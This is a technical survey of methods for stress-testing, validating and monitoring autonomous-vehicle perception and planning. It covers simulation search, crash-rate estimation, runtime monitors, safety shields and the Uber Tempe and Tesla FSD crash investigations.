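*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. It treats a test as a series of moves against the system being tested and chooses them with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its moves through rewards and penalties. The method was first used on aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The 2019 paper reported that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search did, and more efficiently.

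*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the algorithm chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much noise to add to the car's measurements of their position and speed. It lost points for every unusual choice. If a run ended without a failure, it lost another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. The algorithm therefore scored best when it found a failure made up of fairly ordinary steps.

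In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures that the standard method returned were the same. In each, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The car could not have avoided this, so these failures were useless for improving the driving software.

Corso and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which gave extra reward for failures that differed from those already found. In four of the 25 failures then found, the leading car braked too little, and in six the cars came too close to each other. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

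Under the other remedy, a collision counted only if the car had broken a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In one crash found this way, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. Which crashes count as the car's fault depends partly on the reaction time and braking that the rules assume. The study assumed no reaction time and braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so a car at 20 m/s must begin braking 29 metres before a stopped hatchback. Allowing half a second to react raises this to about 41 metres.

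### The boundary between safe and hazardous

With the braking figures above, the longest miss the car can survive is 1.3 seconds at 20 m/s, 2.75 seconds at 15 m/s and 5.2 seconds at 10 m/s. These pairs of speed and duration lie on a hazard boundary. A two-second miss is hazardous at 20 m/s but safe at 15 m/s.

In a real system, the boundary depends on far more than two numbers and has no simple formula. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), a method for finding it. MLCSHE evolves a population of contexts, each with seven parameters such as road shape, weather, time of day and number of pedestrians, alongside a population of possible obstacle-detector outputs, each with up to two obstacles described by 11 parameters apiece. Searching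 the two populations separately is easier than searching all 29 parameters at once, but neither a context nor an output is hazardous by itself. MLCSHE therefore simulates them in pairs and gives each context and output the best score of any pair it belongs to.

Because similar runs can end differently, the boundary is defined by probability. Sharifi and colleagues set it where 10% of similar pairs are unsafe, meaning that the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. For each pair, MLCSHE counts the unsafe runs among similar pairs and calculates a 95% confidence interval for their share, from L to U. The score is

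score = max(|U − 0.1|, |L − 0.1|) / 0.9

and lower is better. An interval from 5% to 20% gives 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A pair with few similar runs gets a poor score because its interval is wide.

The researchers tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. They gave it, a standard genetic algorithm and a random search 1,300 simulations each, and repeated the comparison ten times. The table shows the average number of clearly different pairs that each method found near the boundary, at the middle of three settings for how different they had to be:

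| Highest score allowed | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 101.6 | 29.8 | 17.0 |

MLCSHE found two to three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm, except at the strictest limit shown, where the genetic algorithm did better by concentrating on a small area. No method found any pairs at a limit of 0.01, which requires an interval within 0.9 percentage points of 10%. That takes more than 4,000 similar runs, several times the whole budget.

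The comparison slightly favours MLCSHE, because the researchers tuned its settings on benchmark problems but took those for the genetic algorithm from the literature. They also tested only one driving system in one simulator.

MLCSHE generates artificial detector outputs, so it needs no access to the detector. This is useful because companies often can't see the training data or inner workings of components they buy (Sharifi, 2024, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*). The boundary it finds also stays valid when a supplier retrains the detector, though presumably not when the planner changes. The drawback is that a real detector may never produce some of these outputs, so a team would have to compare them with measured errors before deciding which to fix.

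### Near misses and testing agents

Most simulated drives end without a crash, but some come close. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that looks for these near misses to test further. It uses recorded positions and speeds to forecast where the car's path might have crossed those of other road users. It then cuts out six or ten seconds around the riskiest moments and reruns each clip four times, with a different model of vehicle nearby or a different steering angle for the closest vehicle.

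The researchers compared Foresee with random selection of moments and with SelfOracle, a monitor that flags unfamiliar camera images. They tested two end-to-end driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on routes that had produced no collision. The table gives collisions for ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per route, averaged over three repetitions:

| System | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
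|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Across both systems combined, Foresee exposed 128.70% more failures than random selection and 38.09% more than SelfOracle. The gain over random selection was 187% for InterFuser but only 37% for Transfuser, where the statistical effect was very small. An exhaustive search around every second of the InterFuser drives found 233 collisions. Foresee found about 40% of them in roughly a tenth of the computing time.

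Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable, because Foresee picks the new steering angle at random from the simulator's full range and can make a neighbouring car swerve sharply into the car under test. About three quarters of its collisions were with the side of another vehicle, and the totals do not separate crashes by fault. A test on Apollo was more useful because it revealed a weakness in the planner and controller that engineers can fix. When another vehicle strayed into its lane, Apollo swerved, overcorrected and sometimes wobbled off the road into a wall or pole.

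Foresee changes the traffic, not the sensor data. A team could apply the same idea to the hatchback by taking the last few seconds of a safe approach and adding missed detections of different lengths.

Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided the search among three software agents. One uses a language model to propose scenarios with conditions such as fog or dusk. Another compares each drive with and without the perception error, and the third uses the results to choose what to explore next. The software represents fog by adding errors to a simplified estimate of the positions and speeds of the car and nearby traffic, without generating images or lidar points. A rule-based driver in a lightweight simulator then acts on this estimate.

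| Set-up | Failures per 100 scenarios, motorway | Failures per 100 scenarios, roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share results | 52 | 52 |
| Agents work separately | 14 | 58 |
| Scenario generator alone | 12 | 38 |

Sharing results clearly helped on the motorway but not at the roundabout. Each set-up ran for only 50 iterations. If each iteration tested one scenario, the roundabout rates of 52% and 58% correspond to 26 and 29 failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. One of the study's failure types, the "perception fault", is a dangerous difference between the true and perceived scenes, and the testing software introduces that difference. The study therefore provides evidence about how to organise a search, but little about how a real perception system fails in fog.

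### Failures that don't repeat

A simulator may give different results each time it runs the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes.

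Some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass or fail unpredictably. Estimates of their share vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

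A search picks out extreme results, so it is particularly prone to mistaking chance crashes for signs of a dangerous context. Suppose a team tries 1,000 scenarios, each with a 1% chance of a crash. It will see about ten crashes and may think it has found ten dangerous contexts, although these are no worse than the other 990. If the team repeats each of the ten scenarios ten times, about nine will produce no further crashes. A context that produces a crash in 15 of 20 repetitions is much more likely to be dangerous.

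Another check is to run the test in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) expects results to be more reliable when two simulators agree on them. But two simulators can share a flaw, such as sensor data that are too clean, so agreement doesn't replace a test on a real car.

### Why did the scenario fail?

A search produces thousands of recorded runs, but a condition that is common among the crashes may not have caused them. Suppose 8% of runs in heavy traffic end in a crash and 2% in light traffic, whether or not the sun is low. If traffic is heavy in 80% of the low-sun runs but only 20% of the others, the crash rates are 6.8% and 3.2%, so low sun seems to double the risk even though it has no effect.

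Causal testing corrects for this without new runs. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, set out four steps:

1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to everything it may directly affect.
2. Collect runs, which can be old ones made for another purpose.
3. State the effect to test, for example that low sun does not change the crash rate.
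4. Use the diagram to find other variables that could distort the comparison, adjust for them, and compare the estimated effect with the expected one.

In the example, step 4 would compare low-sun and other runs separately for heavy and light traffic, and the false effect would disappear.

Foster and colleagues used the method on CARLA runs to test whether a driving system performs equally well in a different car. Each run's score was multiplied by a factor of 1 for no infraction, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Switching from a Lincoln to a small BMW lowered this factor by about 0.11 on average for both trained systems, which had learned to drive only in the Lincoln. The estimates were similar when the researchers used half the data, in which no system drove the same route in both cars.

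A system with direct access to the simulator's map and traffic did slightly better in the BMW, which was puzzling at first. Some scenarios started with the car already committing an infraction, and the shorter BMW avoided this more often. The method had shown that the type of car mattered, but the researchers had to inspect the scenarios to find out why.

The estimate depends on the diagram and may be wrong if the team leaves out an important arrow. If no run had low sun, the team cannot estimate the effect of low sun from the data. The estimate is also an average, so to find out whether glare caused a particular crash, the team has to rerun that scenario several times with and without the glare.

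Foster and colleagues assumed that the inputs were independent, but a search may keep combining low sun with high speed because that pairing produces close calls. The team then has to adjust for speed as well. It also has to keep the runs that passed, because it cannot tell from crashes alone what makes a crash more likely.

### Turning biased tests into a crash rate

In the final stage of Innes and Ramamoorthy's search, 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash, yet they estimated the probability of a crash at 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The two numbers differ so much because a search makes failures common on purpose. To recover the real rate, engineers give each run a weight:

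weight = probability of the run in normal use / probability of the run in the biased test

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of the crashes / number of runs

Suppose glare hides the hatchback until it is 40 metres away, which leaves three frames to detect it. Perception misses it in each frame with a probability of 10%, independently, so the true crash rate is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The team raises the miss probability to 50% in its tests, so 0.5³, or 12.5%, of runs crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.1/0.5)³, or 0.008. In 1,000 runs the team can expect 125 crashes, which gives an estimate of 125 × 0.008/1,000, again one in 1,000. The estimate's typical error is about 8%. Without raising the miss probability, the team would need about 140,000 runs for the same precision.

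More crashes do not always give a better estimate of the failure probability. Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried a detector that missed the vehicle ahead half the time at any distance. The car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, but the estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Most of the misses happened when the vehicle ahead was too far away to affect whether the car crashed, and they made the runs extremely improbable for the real detector. A few runs with comparatively large weights dominated the estimate.

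The adaptive method learned to raise the miss rate only at distances where a miss was dangerous. It ran ten stages of 100 simulations, adjusting the miss rates after each stage towards those of the least safe runs, and then ran a final 100. Even so, the standard error of its estimate was about three quarters of the estimate.

Weights are also unreliable when the biased tests rarely include another cause of crashes. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is a turbine transporter, which the perception system never detects, bringing the true crash rate to about two in 1,000. If the search concentrates on glare and includes a transporter in only one run in 10,000, each transporter crash has a weight of 10. About 90% of the time, a set of 1,000 runs contains no transporter, and the estimate is half the true rate. If one transporter does appear, it adds 10/1,000 to the estimate, making it more than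 five times too high.

A common check is the effective sample size of the crashes, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each crash's weight. It is 125 for 125 equal weights and close to 1 if a single weight dominates. But when no transporter appears in the runs, all the weights are equal and the check does not reveal the problem. It is better to reserve a share of the tests for every context in the hazard table, although this works only for contexts that someone has listed. If 5% of runs contain a transporter, each of those crashes has a weight of only 0.02, and the estimate is stable.

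The weights also cannot correct a wrong perception error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy's model draws each miss from the current scene alone and leaves out weather and time of day, so it cannot represent glare that hides a vehicle for seconds at a time. Their estimate is therefore probably far too low, as the hatchback figure was when it assumed independent misses.

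## Detecting trouble while the vehicle is driving

No search covers every context, so a car may still meet one that nobody has tested. A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or behaviour during driving and can raise an alarm or start a fallback. Its designers have to choose what it checks, how early it must warn, where to set the alarm threshold and what the car does after an alarm.

These choices affect one another. In the running example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, can first detect the hatchback at 60 metres and needs 33 metres to stop, which leaves 1.3 seconds for the alarm and the response. A computer can start braking in that time, but a human driver probably can't take over. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) treats three seconds of warning as enough at 30 miles per hour, but the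 car in the example would cover the whole 60 metres in that time.

### What a monitor can watch

| What the monitor checks | Alarm in the running example | Failure it would overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor quality | Too many pixels in the lane ahead are pure white | A turbine transporter in a sharp image |
| Familiarity of the input | The image is unlike those used in training | A hatchback in plain view that the planner ignores |
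| Consistency of outputs | Lidar finds something in the lane, but the object list is empty | An error that all the compared signals share |
| Predicted safety violation | The forecast gap to the vehicle ahead is too small | A vehicle missing from the data behind the forecast |

The simplest checks measure sensor quality and need no trained model. Software can count saturated pixels, or look for a patch of the image that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves, which suggests a smear on the lens. Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera visibility is one example. The car can slow down when such a check finds a problem, even though the check can't determine whether the saturated pixels hide another vehicle.

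### From unfamiliar images to disagreeing networks

SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and three colleagues published in 2020, checks whether camera images are familiar. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The developers train it on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The alarm score is the reconstruction error:

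error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the driving network but is otherwise unconnected to it. It may therefore raise an alarm over an unusual sky that has no effect on steering, or raise none when the driving network makes a mistake on an ordinary road.

Grewal and colleagues instead measured disagreement between steering networks. If five networks choose steering angles of −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they choose −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 degrees, the variance is 50, and the monitor raises an alarm. Grewal and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout.

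The researchers tested these monitors on simulated drives with 265 failures, in which the car left the track. The driving networks followed Nvidia's 2016 design and had learned only from sunny images. Some failures happened in darkness, rain, snow or fog, and others in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately put a badly trained network in control. To set the threshold, they took the highest score in each short window of normal driving, fitted a statistical curve to these scores and chose a value that normal driving should rarely exceed.

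The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were right), followed by recall (the share of failures that the monitor predicted). Both are averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Test | SelfOracle | 5 networks | 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 72% / 95% | 42% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Moderate weather | 44% / 84% | 91% / 89% | 91% / 90% |
| Badly trained network in sunshine | 65% / 57% | 100% / 92% | 98% / 93% |
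| Average | 60% / 79% | 78% / 94% | 96% / 94% |

SelfOracle did worst at predicting the failures in sunshine, as expected, since it checks only the images. The ensembles did much better there. However, they apparently scored recordings of drives that other networks had controlled, so they did not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. Their members' disagreement probably reflected unfamiliar views as the car strayed from its lane.

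Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that even small ensembles raised no false alarms, but with five networks, more than half of the alarms in extreme weather were false. The researchers reported each method at the threshold that worked best in the tests, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. With 50 networks, recall was 100% one second before a failure but only 84% three seconds before. Computing time was not a problem for 50 of these small networks, which took 17.7 milliseconds per image, but modern driving networks are far larger.

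Newer monitors use more than the camera image and the steering network. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) combines messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules over several frames to estimate the risk of a collision within a set time. In simulated highway and urban scenarios, with false alarms in 5% of safe frames, its recall was 37.8 and 29.8 percentage points higher, respectively, than that of the best competing method. Its median warning times were 4.2 and 2.8 seconds, and each check took 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

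EvoEye also searches for scenarios that its current monitor gets wrong and retrains the monitor on them. With the same amount of simulation, this improved a combined measure of precision and recall on previously missed dangers by up to 13.2 points more than random sampling or a search for collisions. That is a clear advance on a monitor that is never retrained. Still, at ten frames a second, false alarms in 5% of frames would mean about 1,800 frames with false alarms an hour. And if perception never reports the hatchback, Apollo's internal messages may look the same as on an empty road.

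### Forecasting a safety violation

Sharifi takes a similar approach in his Ottawa thesis, but forecasts a measurable safety margin. The same study appears in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024). For a lane-keeping car, the safety metric is

distance from the lane centre − 5 metres

and a value of zero or more is a violation. From the last three seconds of this metric, the network's steering outputs and a description of the weather, a forecasting model predicts the next three seconds. It needs no access to the inside of the steering network.

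The model forecasts a range of possible values, so engineers can choose how cautious the alarm should be. At the 0.5 quantile, the monitor raises an alarm only if the middle forecast crosses the limit. At the 0.995 quantile, it uses a value that the model expects the car to exceed only 0.5% of the time. The thesis compared four models, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a network that weighs different moments in the recent past, gave the best overall balance. These are its average results over 30 training runs:

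| Quantile | Violations missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.6 | 12.9 | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 0.95 | 12.3 | 55.1 | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.975 | 7.7 | 67.1 | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| 0.995 | 2.2 | 97.1 | 98.5% | 60.5% |

At the most cautious setting, MQCNN also reached 98.5% recall, but only 46.0% of its alarms were correct. Seq2Seq reached 95.5% recall with 50.5% precision, and DeepAR reached 91.1% recall with 61.0% precision.

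The driving data came from only 31 simulated laps, which Sharifi cut into 175 short episodes. He had far more data, 1,996 scenarios, for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. On the aircraft data, TFT at the same setting predicted practically all sideways violations, with 92.4% precision. Violations of the aircraft's heading limit were rarer, and TFT predicted them with 93.2% recall but only 30.8% precision. Forecasting 12 seconds ahead instead of 3 generally made the predictions less accurate.

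Two things limit what these results imply for the hatchback. The test data apparently came from later parts of the same episodes as the training data, so the monitor was not tested on new scenarios. The method also needs a safety metric that the car can measure while driving, such as its distance from the lane centre. The car can measure the gap to another vehicle only if it has detected that vehicle. Sharifi suggests using front radar to measure the time to a collision, which would help in glare as long as the radar software does not discard echoes from stationary objects.

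### Does high uncertainty predict failure?

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger-scale evidence on uncertainty as a warning signal. The researchers trained one network to drive every vehicle in simulated traffic. Half the vehicles earned a reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain, so the other half got more practice in situations the network found difficult. The researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty from five dropout runs.

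The researchers then tested the network on 10,000 maps from Waymo's public dataset that were not used in training. The tests produced about 113,000 agent episodes, each covering one vehicle's drive. The researchers sorted the episodes by uncertainty into ten equal groups and counted collisions, departures from the road and unfinished drives as failures. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

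That is a strong ranking, but it would make a poor alarm by itself. If a monitor flagged the top tenth, about 85% of its alarms would be false. The three failure rates in the study add up to about 3.6%, which suggests that the top tenth contained a little over 40% of all failures and that the monitor would miss the rest. The study gives no warning times, so it doesn't establish that uncertainty rose before the failures. The network received the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly, without camera or lidar data, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of sensor noise.

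Marvi and colleagues also checked calibration, that is, whether a predicted failure probability of 10% corresponds to failure in about 10% of cases. They used 1,000 training maps to fit a curve that converts uncertainty into failure probability. On the 10,000 test maps, predicted and observed failure rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average.

However, both sets of maps came from the same dataset, and on unfamiliar roads the same uncertainty might go with a higher failure rate. The dropout runs might also agree on a wrong answer, as the ensemble did when every member took the turbine blade for roadside, and the predicted risk would then be too low. Marvi and colleagues tested the network's driving on two other datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2. Its collision rate was 2.25% on the Waymo maps but 9.53% and 9.84% on the others, partly because the surrounding vehicles there followed recorded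 paths and could not react. The curve would still be accurate on those maps only if uncertainty had risen to match, and the researchers did not report testing this.

### Uncertainty that would change the plan

A car may be very uncertain about something irrelevant, such as whether a shape in a distant field is a cow or a hay bale. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty deserves attention only if resolving it would improve the driving decision. The paper's system, SIGMA, uses this principle to decide when the car should query a large model in the cloud.

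SIGMA generates several plausible versions of the scene, which differ in what an object is and exactly where it is. It simulates the planner's response to each version and scores the path for length, travel time, smoothness and collision risk. The expected planning gain is how much this score would improve, on average, if the true version were known.

For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the white patch hides a vehicle. Braking always carries a penalty of 10 points, while driving on carries a penalty of 1,000 if a vehicle is there and none if the road is clear. Without more information, braking is the better choice, with a penalty of 10. With perfect information, the car would brake only 5% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.5, so the information is worth 9.5 points. For the shape in the field, the car would drive on either way, so more information is worth nothing.

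In CARLA, SIGMA halved unnecessary cloud requests compared with asking at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successful drives by more than 6%. The principle is sensible for any monitor, because it removes alarms that would not change what the car does. But the scenes SIGMA generates must include the true one. If none of them contains a turbine blade in the lane, the expected gain from asking is zero when the car most needs help. The answer must also arrive in time, since the car travels 20 metres during a one-second wait.

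### Why most alarms can be false

The simulated tests contained many failures, but dangerous moments on the road are rare. Suppose one interval in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of the dangerous intervals and raises false alarms in 1% of the safe ones. In a million intervals, it detects 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 106 is true.

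If each interval lasts a second, the car has a false alarm about every 100 seconds. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 safe intervals. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 31,500 safe intervals in a row without a false alarm, or nearly nine hours of driving. Grewal and colleagues used a single normal simulation per benchmark to set thresholds as strict as one in 100,000, so they had to extrapolate the fitted curve far beyond the scores they had observed.

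Requiring two alarms in a row would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% only if false alarms were independent. Low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a second later. A better option is to adjust the threshold to the context. If one in 100 intervals in low sun is dangerous, about half the alarms from a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will be true in those conditions, so the car can respond more strongly to an alarm at sunset than at noon.

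### Checking outputs against each other

A monitor can also check for contradictions without estimating uncertainty. A temporal consistency check does this by comparing successive outputs. An object that perception labels as a lorry in one frame should not become a bicycle in the next, and a vehicle 50 metres ahead should not vanish from an open road. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time, and software can check them during driving. These rules would catch a car that flickers in and out of the object list, but not one that never appears on it.

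To detect objects that perception has missed or falsely reported, a monitor needs a second source of information. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that divides the area around the car into a grid and uses lidar points to estimate the probability that each cell is occupied. It can then identify a possible missed object when a cell is probably occupied but no reported object covers it, and a possible false detection when a reported object covers only empty cells. Because the grid contains no object classes, the monitor can flag an obstacle that the trained model never learned to recognize.

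The designers have to allow some tolerance for lidar noise. The smallest position error that the check is certain to detect is

√2 × (cell size + safety margin) + uncertainty of the object's edge

This is about 87 centimetres with 20-centimetre cells, a 20-centimetre margin and 30 centimetres of uncertainty at the edge. Buerkle and colleagues treat an error of 1 metre, about half a lane, as potentially critical, so these settings would be adequate. A larger margin would reduce false alarms but let larger errors through. The check is better at finding objects that perception has placed too far away than ones it has placed too close, and placing them too far away is the more dangerous error.

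A separate plausibility check uses each object's recent motion. If the perception system reports that the stopped hatchback is moving away at 10 m/s, the hatchback should be 5 metres farther along the road after half a second. If its measured position has hardly changed, the reported speed is wrong. The monitor also flags acceleration, braking or turning that no real vehicle could manage. A constant speed error produces no impossible acceleration, so the monitor can find it only by comparing positions, which usually works better over longer intervals.

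Lidar can fail too. If fog weakens its echo from the hatchback too much, the grid stays empty and matches the output of a perception system that has missed the hatchback. The monitor also discards points on the ground and on structures that the vehicle can pass beneath, so a turbine blade that overhangs the lane might disappear from the grid if the software misjudges its height.

### What to do after an alarm

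A car that detects trouble can slow down, pull over, stop in its lane, switch to a simpler and more trusted controller, or ask a human to take over. Grewal et al. and Sharifi rate their monitors with a score that weights recall much more than precision, because they consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm. This weighting makes sense for Sharifi's taxiing aircraft, where a false alarm may delay a flight, but it is less convincing for a car on a busy road, where stopping can itself cause a crash.

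If a car stops in its lane in low sun, the drivers behind it face the same hazard as in the running example, a stopped vehicle. Suppose another car is following 15 metres behind at 20 m/s, and its driver needs one second to react. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s² and the second then brakes equally hard, they collide with a speed difference of 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s², the driver behind can respond before the gap shrinks by more than about 1.5 metres.

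But stopping at 2 m/s² takes 100 metres, and the car can't detect the hatchback until it is 60 metres away. Gentle braking therefore requires an earlier alarm. A check of sensor quality can often provide one, because the glare is visible before the hatchback is. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s at that gentle rate takes 44 metres and roughly doubles the number of frames in which perception can detect the hatchback in time. A false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds.

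Hard braking makes more sense when a second sensor detects something in the lane. Pulling onto the shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but the car may have to change lanes using the same perception system that just triggered the alarm. Switching to a simpler controller has the same weakness if both controllers use the same object list.

### Safety shields and their assumption

A safety shield checks each command from an untrusted controller and replaces it if the risk is too high. Engineers build one in four steps:

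1. Write the safety requirement as a formal rule, such as "the car never touches another vehicle".
2. Build a model of the surroundings that gives the probability of each next state after each possible action.
3. Work backwards from the states that break the rule to calculate, for every state and action, the probability of breaking it later.
4. During driving, override any command for which this probability exceeds a chosen limit, such as 0.1%.

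Under this model, the shield guarantees that the risk stays within the limit as long as a safe enough action exists. Shields are attractive for neural networks because this guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller was trained. However, it holds only if the model accurately describes everything that matters for safety.

If the model uses a braking rate of 6 m/s², the shield may let the car continue at 20 m/s until it is 33 metres from the hatchback. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it would still hit the hatchback at about 14 m/s.

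The model of perception errors matters just as much. A shield with a limit of 0.1% would let the car keep its speed if the model treats misses as independent, but would slow the car down if the model allows for misses that last five frames on average, because the chance of missing the hatchback is then 0.7%.

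## Reading crash investigations and recalls

A shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about braking and perception, and a crash on a public road is sometimes the first evidence that one of them was wrong. Crash reports are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody chose the conditions or decided beforehand what to record. In the United States, most of the public record comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects and can order recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

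### Working back from the crash

An engineer can read a field report in five steps:

1. Note the date, place, speed and software version, and whether a human was supposed to be watching the road.
2. Establish what the sensors received. Video of a white windscreen is good evidence of glare, and a weather report of a sunny evening is much weaker.
3. Establish what perception reported at each moment, including objects that it lost and found again.
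4. Establish what the planner did with that information, and whether the car warned anyone.
5. List the missing records, and name a cause only if the available ones rule out the others. "Vehicle missed in glare, reason unknown" is a perfectly good entry.

NHTSA's 2 July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), is a useful checklist for these steps. For each crash, the agency asks for the software version, the number and type of visibility warnings, the time from the last warning to the crash, and the speed at impact. It also asks for the car's data logs, video with and without the software's annotations, and images of the software's planned path. The plain video helps with step 2, the annotated video with step 3, and the planned path with step 4. The public filings on Tesla and Waymo contain almost none of this information.

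### Tempe, 2018

The NTSB's 2019 report on the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is an older case with an unusually full record. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running driving software from the ride-hailing company Uber hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, the same speed as in the running example. From the software's logs, investigators reconstructed how it had interpreted her:

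| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
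| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors first detected her from about 110 metres away. Even 2.6 seconds before impact she was about 50 metres ahead, well beyond the 33 metres that the car in the running example needs to stop. But the software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, and it discarded them whenever the object's class changed. Her class changed repeatedly, so the software never identified her steady movement across the road. When it did detect the danger, a rule meant to prevent needless emergency braking delayed its response by one second.

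Sensor noise explains little of this crash, since the radar and lidar detected her in the dark in good time. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, which is a gap in the developers' knowledge. The tracker also discarded information it already had, as Apollo's tracker did with the simulated pedestrian. It is unclear from the logs why her classification kept changing, and therefore whether more training images of people pushing bicycles would have prevented it.

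The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Both findings are reasonable, but an engineer who read only the probable cause would learn nothing about the tracker. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

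### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla is closer to the running example, though far less of the evidence is public. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 in response to four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), the agency attributes the poor visibility to conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

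On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last before a recall. NHTSA's summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes and still one death. In its opening document for the new stage, the agency raised the estimated number of vehicles from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, which includes newer model years. Both figures count all cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they malfunctioned.

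The allegation also became more specific. In 2024, NHTSA described a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026, it described a failure of Tesla's "degradation detection system", the runtime monitor that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

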